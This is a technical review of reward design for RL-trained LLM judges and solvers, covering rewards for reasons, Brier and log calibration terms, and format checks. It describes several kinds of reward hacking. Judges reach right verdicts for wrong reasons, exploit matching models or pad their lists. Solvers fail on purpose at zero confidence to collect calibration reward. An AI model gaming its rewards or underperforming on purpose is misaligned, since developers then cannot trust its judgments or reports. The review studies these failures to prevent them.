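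Human critiques are also scarce. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had them. For the rest, the team trained a second model to predict the score, and kept updating it on the judge's latest critiques because a frozen predictor became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques did worse than giving no bonus, which the team attributes to the inconsistent rewards.

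With the bonus, the 7-billion-parameter judge improved on all seven benchmarks, and its average rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which is higher than the average of its seven scores.) Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained a downstream model against each judge. The model trained with the bonus judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four other models acting as referees, and it wrote shorter answers.

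### Turning human explanations into a checklist

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a second team at Alibaba (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made nearly the whole reward depend on the reasons. They first had GPT-5 split each HelpSteer3 explanation into separate points, keep specific faults that the answers confirm, drop vague remarks such as "overall poor", and merge duplicates. The team read 93 of the resulting lists and found them faithful to the original explanations. Their test set has 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each.

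The judge lists its reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. A matching model compares this list with the human one and scores each human point from 0 (missed) to 1 (fully made). A reason that calls an answer illogical without saying where gets 0. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so one broad remark can't count for several. Rationale consistency is the total of these scores divided by the number of human points, averaged over all pairs.

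The training reward uses average precision, a measure from search-engine research that gives more credit to matches near the top of a list:

R_rationale = (sum of P@k over every position k that holds a match) / (number of human points)

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match, and R_outcome is the accuracy reward.

One of the paper's own cases shows how this works. A user had asked for a fighting character's move list for the video game *Streets of Rage*. The human checklist had three points against the second answer: it called the setting "streets of anger", formatted its lists inconsistently, and left out a section on unique abilities. A judge trained with the combined reward gave five reasons, and the first, third and fifth matched. The values of P@k at those positions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so:

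R_rationale = (1 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.76

The reward is 0.76 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge found every point on the human checklist, so its rationale consistency on this pair is 1. It lost reward for listing two unmatched reasons above matched ones, although both unmatched reasons pointed to real spelling mistakes that the annotators had left out.

Before training, the same model gave five reasons, and only the second matched, which would earn 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. After training on accuracy alone, none of its reasons matched, which would earn 0.

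Suppose one judge wrote all three of these lists, each with a right verdict, and gave a wrong verdict in a fourth judgment. Under the accuracy reward, each right verdict has an advantage of +0.58. Under the combined reward, the advantages are +1.69 for the best list, −0.21 for the list with one match, and −0.74 for both the list with no matches and the wrong verdict. Training with the combined reward therefore discourages a right verdict without matching reasons as much as a wrong one. Under Wang, Wang and colleagues' rule, the right verdict without matching reasons would still receive a reward of 1.

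### Results with the combined reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges of two sizes with GRPO and changed only the reward. RM-Bench, the second benchmark in the table, tests whether a judge can spot small differences in substance when the answers also differ in style.

| Benchmark (% right) | 14B, accuracy only | 14B, combined | 30B, accuracy only | 30B, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
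| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |

The JudgeBench gains amount to about 32 and 22 of its 350 pairs. That is a large improvement for a change of reward, but the comparison doesn't show that it came from removing shortcuts. It could also have come from the extra information in the combined reward, since a list of specific faults gives the judge far more detail per pair than the label "A is better".

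The reasons themselves changed even more. One-sided praise means a reason that praises one answer without comparing it to the other.

| Measure | Before training | Accuracy only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 pairs | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| One-sided praise, share of all reasons | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

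Accuracy training made bad reasons much more common. The accuracy reward didn't reveal this, because both judges earned nearly the same accuracy reward throughout training. Wang, Liu and colleagues examined the reasons and concluded that the judge had stopped doing the laborious checking and instead relied on easier cues that earned about as much reward.

The fall in one-sided praise to 0.05% is weak evidence that the judge now weighs the two answers against each other. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors when splitting the human explanations, so praise could almost never match a human point, and praise placed above a match lowered the reward. The judge therefore learned to list faults. A list of specific faults is still more useful than "Response B is more detailed".

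This may also help explain why consistency rose much less on creative writing, by 0.014 over the untrained model compared with 0.121 on HelpSteer3. The creative writing test has 207 pairs, and a different group of annotators listed the reasons, including strengths as well as faults. Here, the combined reward mostly prevented the decline that accuracy training caused, and taught the judge little about which reasons matter in a new field.

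Lai and colleagues tested a similar idea with a different algorithm and a stricter reward of 1 if both the verdict and the reasons pass and 0 otherwise. In their 14-billion-parameter judge, accuracy training raised the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, and the stricter reward lowered it to 29.2%. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy training barely changed the share (45.8% to 44.6%), while the stricter reward lowered it to 34.6%. So training on accuracy alone doesn't always make the reasons worse, but it didn't improve them much at either size.

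The verdicts improved less than the reasons. Compared with accuracy training, the stricter reward raised the larger judge's accuracy from 75.5% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3 and from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2, but left it at 65.7% on a third benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and did the final scoring, so some of the improvement in reasons may come from the judge learning to write explanations like Gemini's.

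### Results for a model trained on the verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained a downstream model with each 30-billion-parameter judge and tested these downstream models on Arena-Hard-V2. Ranges in brackets are the reported confidence intervals.

| Downstream model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 41.1 (38.8–43.3) | 12.6 (11.0–13.9) |
| Trained on the accuracy-only judge | 62.0 (60.3–63.6) | 19.1 (17.5–20.9) |
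| Trained on the combined-reward judge | 69.1 (67.5–71.0) | 21.2 (19.6–23.4) |

The seven-point difference on creative writing is well outside the intervals, but on hard prompts the intervals overlap. The team suggests that creative requests contain many small requirements, such as a word limit or an element the story must include, and that a judge trained to cite evidence is more likely to check them. This is plausible, but Arena-Hard-V2 is the benchmark on which another downstream model did well by fooling judges.

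Lai and colleagues tested their downstream models on eight benchmarks. A program can mark five of them, which cover maths, science questions, code and precise instructions. The starting model averaged 57.8% on those five. Training against the 14-billion-parameter accuracy-only judge lowered the average to 55.8%, while training against the better one, which had the stricter reward, lowered it only to 57.0%. All the improvement over the starting model came from the other three benchmarks, which language models score.

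### What "deceptive alignment" means here

Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety research, the phrase usually means that a model with its own goals behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. The team's experiments do not test for this. In their leading example, OpenAI's o3-mini picked the better of two sets of adverts but praised its emoji and clear labels. Instead of counting characters, it noted that one answer claimed to respect the user's limit of 100. Lai and colleagues' term for the same thing, "spurious correctness", fits better because the example shows careless judging, with no intent to deceive.

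### Do the verdicts follow from the reasons?

Both teams at Alibaba reward reasons only when the verdict is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried removing the outcome reward and rewarding the reasons alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They report this briefly and without figures, but it shows that a judge can write a good list of faults and still choose the answer that the list shows to be worse.

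Multiplying the two rewards removes the incentive to ignore the verdict, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether the verdict follows from the reasons. Suppose two judges both write lists of reasons worth 0.5 on every pair. One uses its list to choose the winner, the other picks the longer answer, and each is right 70% of the time. Both earn 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on average, so the reward doesn't favor the judge that uses its reasons.

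The rationale term therefore discourages the length rule only when a judge that follows the rule also writes poor reasons. In practice, the term may still help a good deal. A judge that has learned to find the faults in both answers has the information it needs to judge correctly the other 30% of pairs, where the length rule fails, and the outcome reward then reinforces the use of that information. This would fit the gains on JudgeBench, though no one has shown that it caused them.

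### Exploiting the match

A judge can also learn to exploit the matching model, as the repeated critiques showed. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, their small matching model agreed with human labels on 42 of 49 critiques, or 85.7%. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. A judge that writes thousands of critiques during training has many chances to find the kinds that the matching model misjudges.

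A judge can exploit average precision by adding extra reasons to the end of its list. These can't lower the reward, because an unmatched reason does so only if a match comes after it, and another match would raise it. In the video game example, the untrained judge's list scored 0.17 for one match in second place. If the judge added five more reasons and the tenth on the list matched, P@10 would be 2/10 and the score would rise to 0.23. During training, Wang, Liu and colleagues limited the number of reasons only through the maximum output length. They fixed the number when testing, so longer lists can't explain the rise in rationale consistency to 0.37.

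That test also used a different matching model, DeepSeek-R1, which makes it less likely that the judge had only learned to get high scores from the model used in training. In a separate check, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model gave almost identical average scores to a range of judges. This suggests the scores are reliable, but two matching models can agree on ordinary lists and still share a weakness that training would find.

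Rewarding sound reasons also means collecting explanations from people. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that asking annotators for reasons is good practice anyway, and that models can't yet replace them, because even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points people made. Lai and colleagues instead had a model write most of their reference explanations. To the objection that a pair may have several valid explanations, they reply that strong models mostly agree with the references, but that agreement could also come from habits that strong models share.

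### Scoring reasons without human explanations

In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare two analyses of the same pair of answers and prefer the one that had led to the right verdict. This needs only ordinary labels. Adding 3,400 such comparisons to 13,700 answer pairs raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 77.6% to 80.3%, while adding the same number of ordinary pairs raised it to 79.1%. But the label for an analysis still depends only on whether its verdict was right, so a lucky guess with poor reasons counts as better than any analysis that reached the wrong verdict. The labels also don't distinguish between two analyses that both reached the right verdict.

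Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, directly address the link between reasons and verdict. They point out that a sound critique can differ from the human one, and that a critique resembling the human one can rest on false claims. Their method, DeCert, gives each explanation three scores: whether its claims are true and follow from one another, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the claims that hold up are enough to justify the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product, so one very low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.42 instead of 0.6.

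The third score is calculated by assuming the worst case on every criterion the explanation doesn't settle. For a coding question, correctness counts for 40%, following instructions for 25%, completeness for 20% and clarity for 15%. If the explanation establishes only that answer A is more correct, answer B might still win on everything else, so the support for A is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. If it also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the support is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30, and A wins regardless of the other criteria. A judge that picks the longer answer and then lists a few true but minor faults would score badly, even if those faults were on a human checklist.

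DeCert uses these scores to choose training comparisons in advance, rather than as a reward during reinforcement learning. It samples eight judgments of each pair, and where all eight verdicts are right, it trains the judge to prefer the best-supported explanation to the worst-supported one. Adding these comparisons raised agreement with the human checklists from 0.22 to 0.26, although the training used no human explanations. The judges' verdicts also became more consistent across the two orders, as they did in ReflectRM.

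Sun and colleagues then edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important difference between the two answers, and checked whether the judge's explanation changed with it. For their judge built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of explanations that updated rose from 64.5% to 88.9%, and the share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. A judge reciting stock phrases would fail this test, so the result is good evidence that the explanations depend on the answers, but much weaker evidence that they determine the verdicts. A judge could choose the longer answer for its length, then read both answers carefully and write accurate reasons for that choice. Sun and colleagues accept that their tests do not establish that the reasons reflect how the model decides.

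## Does a calibration term discourage guessing, and when can it be exploited?

An accuracy reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded verdict. Scoring the evaluator's reasons helps to separate the two, but someone has to supply good reasons to compare them with. A calibration term needs only the labels that the accuracy reward already uses. The evaluator states its confidence in each verdict and loses reward for being confident when wrong or doubtful when right.

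Researchers developed calibration terms mainly for models that solve problems, and nearly all the evidence on how heavily to weight them comes from such solvers. This matters because a solver can easily produce an answer that it can tell is wrong, whereas an evaluator with two possible verdicts can't rule out one without finding the right one.

### Paying for honest confidence

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that an accuracy reward does not depend on the solver's confidence. Such a reward therefore does not discourage confident errors, and solvers trained this way do become overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with an accuracy reward. Its average confidence on a competition set rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, though it solved fewer than half the problems.

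Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer a question and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the accuracy reward. With a weight k on the Brier score, the reward is:

R = a − k(q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. RLCR sets k to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 0.5, a right answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25.

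Now let p be the true probability that the answer is right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives:

Expected R = p − k[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p − kp(1 − p) − k(q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence q, and it is zero when q equals p. Stating the true probability is therefore always best, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A model that does so receives an average reward of p − kp(1 − p).

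A solver with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average under the accuracy reward, whatever confidence it states. With the calibration term at k = 1, it earns an average of −0.8 if it claims certainty and +0.01 if it states 10% confidence. The term therefore removes most of the reward for guessing and heavily penalizes bluffing, though a guess stated with 10% confidence still earns slightly more than zero.

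### When a wrong answer pays

A solver can also avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Its Brier score is then perfect, and it earns exactly 0. An honest attempt with probability p of success earns p[1 − k(1 − p)] on average, which is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. This can't happen if k is 1 or less. If k is 2, failing on purpose earns more than an honest attempt on every question where the chance of success is below 50%, and if k is 4, on every question where it is below 75%.

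The slope of the honest reward, 1 − k + 2kp, is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. The reward therefore rises with p everywhere only if k is at most 1, which is the same limit as before.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is another proper scoring rule, which adds k ln(q) to the reward for a right answer and k ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Both logarithms are negative, and neither has a lower limit. The slope of the honest reward is now 1 + k ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative for small enough p, however small k is. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt, compared with 0 for deliberate failure.

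| Chance of being right | Accuracy only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Log, weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test this. The solver saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, with zero confidence. The solver trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. The one trained with the log score answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but an accuracy of 0.

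Dropping the accuracy reward altogether has the same effect. When the team took a solver already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone, the solver began to give empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0.

An incentive to fail doesn't always lead to failure. The team also tried the log score on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the solver often had a low chance of success. It still reached 59.5% on the test questions, compared with 62.1% under the Brier score, and showed no sign of giving up on purpose.

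### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, a study led from the National University of Singapore, worked out which rewards are safe in general. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three requirements:

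- More confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one.
- Stating the true probability gives the best expected reward.
- An honest model never earns less by being more likely to be right.

They prove that these hold exactly when f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal and never positive, and f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero. For the Brier reward, both ratios are −2k, so only the condition at zero confidence remains to be checked. The reward there is 1 − k for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which again limits k to 1. Any proper scoring rule can be checked easily by testing whether a right answer at zero confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. The log score fails this test because its reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

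The team trained three small solvers: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and the E2B version of Gemma 4. They used two maths datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, along with HotpotQA and a version of it with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, the only model trained on all four datasets.

| Questions | Accuracy only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Log, weight 1 | Log, weight 0.19 |
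| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 |

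With a Brier weight of 1, accuracy stayed within about two points of accuracy-only training. Doubling the weight made accuracy collapse on DeepMath. On the modified HotpotQA questions, it reduced accuracy by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts for a solver that gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of such a run, the solver might answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

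BigMath is the exception. The solver got only about 32% of its hard questions right, so at weight 2 it would have gained by giving up on many of them, yet its accuracy hardly changed. Average accuracy may explain the difference. On DeepMath, accuracy was near or below 50% at every difficulty level, so a solver could gain by giving up on everything. On BigMath, the solver got most of the easy and medium questions right, so giving up on everything would have lowered its reward. To gain, it would have had to single out the hard questions and try wrong answers at low confidence on enough of them for training to reinforce the habit. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when solvers find the exploit.

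The log score did no harm at a weight of 0.19. At that weight, failing deliberately raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%, so there is little to gain from it. The team suggests restricting stated confidence to exclude values very close to 0 and 1, which would remove the remaining incentive.

Passing the test for a safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One of the safe rewards in the study penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, and with it the same solver reached only 33.1% on easy DeepMath questions, 20 points below accuracy-only training. The Brier score, by contrast, penalizes overstating confidence by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2. In most of the study's experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily did produce less confident solvers. A developer could use such a reward to correct a known bias, but the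 DeepMath result is a reason to check accuracy as well.

### Does the term cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found that a calibration term with weight 1 caused almost no loss of accuracy. It greatly improved calibration, and part of the improvement carried over to six kinds of question absent from training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. On these questions, it was 0.21 for the solver trained on HotpotQA with the calibration term, compared with 0.46 after accuracy training and 0.40 before any training. Asking the accuracy-trained solver to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

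A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in finding its mistakes, like the length rule that always states 70%. Damani and colleagues saw a version of this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The accuracy-trained solver stated confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question, and it looked well calibrated because it was right about 90% of the time.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. On maths, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. A separate model trained only to predict whether the solver was right reached 0.78, with the same calibration error as RLCR.

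Later teams using RLCR as a baseline have often found a larger drop in accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports tests on three models. All the models in the table are solvers.

| Team | Solver and test | Accuracy, without → with the Brier term | Calibration error, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
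| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, three maths sets | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, five maths sets | 57.4 → 56.5 | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, six maths sets | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, six maths sets | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, six maths sets | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 |

Ma and colleagues' average combines gains on easier tests with losses on harder ones. With the Brier term, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points on the three easier sets. It fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME24 and from 28.3% to 24.1% on AIME25, two sets of hard competition problems. It also fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test.

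The reward formula may explain this. At k = 1, a solver that honestly reports its chance of success, p, earns an average reward of p². Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the accuracy reward, both add 0.10. The Brier term weakens the incentive to improve on questions with a chance of success below 50% and strengthens it above. A smaller weight would preserve more of the incentive on hard questions. At k = 0.5, for example, going from 10% to 20% adds 0.065. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a drop of 7.2 points amounts to about two problems.

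Ma and colleagues offer another explanation. Confident answers tend to be right more often than doubtful ones, so training for accuracy reinforces them and raises the solver's average confidence. If the solver is already overconfident, calibration requires that average to fall. They prove that under these conditions accuracy and calibration push the model in opposite directions. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof that the best possible solver is both accurate and calibrated, because the conflict arises during training, and a finite training run may not reach that optimum.

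Their remedy is to give the reasoning and answer tokens an advantage based only on accuracy, and the confidence tokens one based only on calibration. With this separation, average accuracy on the five maths sets was 60.8% and calibration error was 0.13, compared with 57.3% and 0.26 without it. Separating the credit also removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because a good calibration score no longer reinforces the answer that made it possible. Damani and colleagues found the same protection when they restricted their calibration-only reward to the analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy held at 62.0%, whereas it had fallen to 0 without the restriction.

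The confidence reward in Ma and colleagues' method is based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were simply whether the answer was right, a solver with a 70% chance of being right would get the smallest average penalty by reporting 100% confidence (0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 70%). To reduce this incentive to overstate confidence, Ma and colleagues use a target that mixes the outcome with the average accuracy of the group of answers sampled for the same question.

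*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) describes a different weakness of linear rewards, in a model that scores its own answers and is rewarded for matching an external judge's scores. The model could get most of the reward by always predicting a score near the judge's average. Raising the agreement measure to a power increased the penalty for large errors and made the predictions more spread out.

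RL-ARC keeps the Brier term and also has the solver report its confidence that its reasoning is sound. For right answers, the reward falls by the squared gap between the two confidences. For wrong answers, it falls by the square of the confidence in the reasoning. Each penalty has its own weight. Lee and Lee's solvers recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost, reaching 56.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, 66.1% with Qwen3-8B and 56.7% with Llama-8B. Their calibration errors were also lower, at 0.18, 0.15 and 0.25 respectively.

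Part of that improvement may come from a bias in the reward. With both extra weights set to 1, the formula implies that a solver with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. Unless the solver is certain to be right, the best confidence to state is always below the true probability. Since these solvers start out overconfident, this bias brings their stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

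### The safe weight for an evaluator

The following result is derived from the reward formula, not from experiments. Suppose a pairwise evaluator gives answer A a probability p of being better, where p is at least 50%. If it picks A and reports a confidence of p, it earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. If it picks B and reports a confidence of 1 − p, it earns (1 − p) − kp(1 − p). The Brier penalty is the same in both cases, so picking A earns 2p − 1 more whatever the penalty's weight k, and the evaluator never gains by choosing the less likely verdict. The same argument applies to the log score and to any evaluator that judges single answers correct or incorrect.

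The danger returns if the evaluator has some other way to be certain of being wrong. It might declare a tie when the labels contain no ties, abstain, or write something that the program cannot read. If such a response earns 0, it has a higher expected reward than a real verdict whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, just as it does for a solver. With two possible verdicts, the better one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so this can happen only if k exceeds 2. With four options, the best one has at least a 25% chance, and the threshold for k falls to 4/3. For n options, the threshold is n/(n − 1).

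| Possible verdicts | Largest safe Brier weight | Largest safe log weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Open-ended answer | 1.00 | None |

With more than two options, the evaluator can avoid the calibration penalty without a tie or an abstention by picking an answer it has ruled out and reporting zero confidence. Suppose it has ruled out one of four answers and can't choose among the other three. Picking the ruled-out answer at zero confidence earns 0. Picking one of the other three and honestly reporting 1/3 confidence earns 1/3 − 2k/9 on average, which is negative once k exceeds 1.5.

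RLCR's weight of 1 is within every Brier limit in the table, but the same weight is too high for the log score. A two-verdict evaluator trained with the log score at that weight would gain by escaping on any pair where it was less than about 65% sure, and these are the hard pairs on which developers most need it to try.

A developer who wants a larger weight on the calibration term can also penalize ties and unreadable outputs. If these earn −1 instead of 0, the limit on the Brier weight for two verdicts rises from 2 to 6. Penalizing ties works only if no correct label is a tie. An evaluator that must sometimes report a tie has three legitimate verdicts, and its limit is 1.5 if an unreadable output earns 0.

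### What calibration does to a shortcut

The length rule is right on 70% of pairs. If it always gives 70% as its confidence, it earns 0.7² = 0.49 on average at k = 1. A judge that reads the answers and is right on 90% of one half of the pairs and 50% of the other half is also right on 70% overall, so both earn the same accuracy reward. If the judge can tell the two halves apart and gives confidences of 90% and 50%, it earns (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 on average.

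The calibration term therefore gives the judge that reads an advantage of only 0.04, and only because its stated confidence is higher when it is right. If it stated 70% on every pair, it would earn 0.49, the same as the length rule. The advantage is proportional to the weight, so it reaches 0.08 at k = 2. An evaluator that chooses between two verdicts and can't earn more by avoiding an honest one can use such a weight safely, but a solver can't.

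An evaluator that uses a shortcut can also report accurately how likely it is to be right. Suppose the longer answer is better in 90% of pairs when it is much longer, and in 50% when the lengths are close. An evaluator that looks only at length can then state 90% and 50% confidence, and get the same 0.53 as the judge that reads the answers. A proper scoring rule rewards the use of any cue that carries information about the label, whether the cue is a sign of quality or merely accompanies quality in the training data.

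Position is different, at least when developers shuffle the answers, because it then carries no information about the label and should not affect stated confidence. A judge that always picks the first answer and states 80% is right half the time, so its average reward is 0.16 at k = 1. If it states 50% instead, its average reward is 0.25. It may still break ties by picking the first answer, and its verdict will still flip when the answers are swapped, but the developer can tell from the 50% that the verdict means little.

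The warning becomes less reliable when the evaluator judges answers unlike those it was trained on. A length rule that is right 70% of the time in training, and reports 70% confidence, will still report 70% after a downstream model has learned to pad its answers, even though the rule may then be right far less often. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* therefore requires a reward's stated probabilities to remain accurate as the model trained on it changes. A calibration term measured on a fixed set of pairs cannot guarantee this.

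### Tests on trained evaluators

Few studies have tested this directly. The closest is *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained pairwise judges to state the probability that answer B is better. The reward was either 1 minus the squared difference between this probability and the label, or a log score restricted to avoid extreme values. Neither version included a separate accuracy reward.

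Removing the accuracy term from the reward ruined Damani and colleagues' solver but did no such harm to Li and colleagues' judge. A solver produces the answer whose correctness it must predict, so it can make the outcome predictable by answering badly. The judge predicts a label it cannot influence, so it can increase its reward only by moving its probability towards that label, which also tends to improve the verdict. Li and colleagues also gave unreadable outputs the lowest possible reward, so the judge could not benefit from failing to give a readable prediction.

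They trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each, and included every pair in both orders. To simulate a varied population of human judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels while playing a randomly chosen persona. The table compares each model before and after training on the Brier reward. For the results before training, the team prompted the model to reason and state a probability. Asymmetry is the average amount by which the probabilities for the same answer differ between the two orders, so a judge unaffected by order would score zero.

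| Measure | Gemma-2-9B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the majority label | 78.9% → 87.1% | 72.4% → 85.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.087 → 0.088 | 0.169 → 0.102 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 80.9% → 89.3% | 64.0% → 90.1% |
| Asymmetry | 0.171 → 0.103 | 0.312 → 0.096 |

The fall in order bias matches the derivation's prediction for a cue that carries no information. But the reward may not be the only cause, because the training data contained every pair in both orders. Qwen models trained by imitation, also with swapped pairs, gave the same verdict in both orders about 83% of the time. They were trained on only a tenth as many prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect either. The natural control would be a judge trained with an accuracy reward on the same data, but the main experiments don't include one.

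Calibration improved less evenly. Gemma's calibration error did not improve, although its probabilities came closer to the share of persona votes. Adjusting an untrained judge's probabilities with a single constant gave Gemma a slightly lower error of 0.083 but left the judge's verdicts unchanged. The Brier reward did better than the log reward on all of these measures for both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the log score's heavy penalties for confident errors, which can make training unstable.

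They did not test whether the judges became less reliant on length or style. The labels all came from Gemini, so if its personas shared a preference for long answers, a perfectly calibrated judge would reproduce that preference. There is some evidence that the training carried over to human preferences. On a separate set of 1,000 pairs, each labeled by three people, the trained judges agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

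Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a verifier that reads two solutions to a maths or coding problem and rates each from 0 to 10 for correctness. Their reward is a log score that converts a rating v into a probability of 0.1 + 0.08v. The probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the penalty for any single error. But the conversion also leads the ratings to exaggerate the verifier's confidence slightly. A verifier that is 70% sure that a solution is correct maximises its expected reward by giving a rating of 7.5, and one that is at least 90% sure does so by giving a 10.

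Before training, this verifier gave high ratings to almost everything. Afterwards it was much better at recognizing pairs in which both solutions were wrong, which a judge forced to pick a winner cannot report. This is evidence that training reduced one shortcut, approving whatever it reads, but the team tested no other shortcuts and did not compare the reward with a plain accuracy reward.

When the team added coding problems, the ratings began to cluster around 5. An honest verifier should do this when it can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but a verifier that rates everything 5 is useless, and identical ratings within a group stall GRPO. The team responded by allowing longer outputs, using larger batches, rewarding variety in the outputs and removing the hardest problems. Because they made all these changes at once, it is unclear which mattered.

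Raj and colleagues gave their judge a score-based calibration term, which helps prevent that kind of stall because it still distinguishes between samples that all pick the same side. Their judge's calibration kept improving after its accuracy had plateaued.

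## Do format rewards make an evaluator harder to fool or only tidier?

Unlike a calibration term, a format term does not depend on the label. A program checks only the layout of the output: whether the reasoning is between the required tags, the verdict is in the right place, and any score is in the permitted range. For evaluators that can run code, it may also enforce a limit on tool calls.

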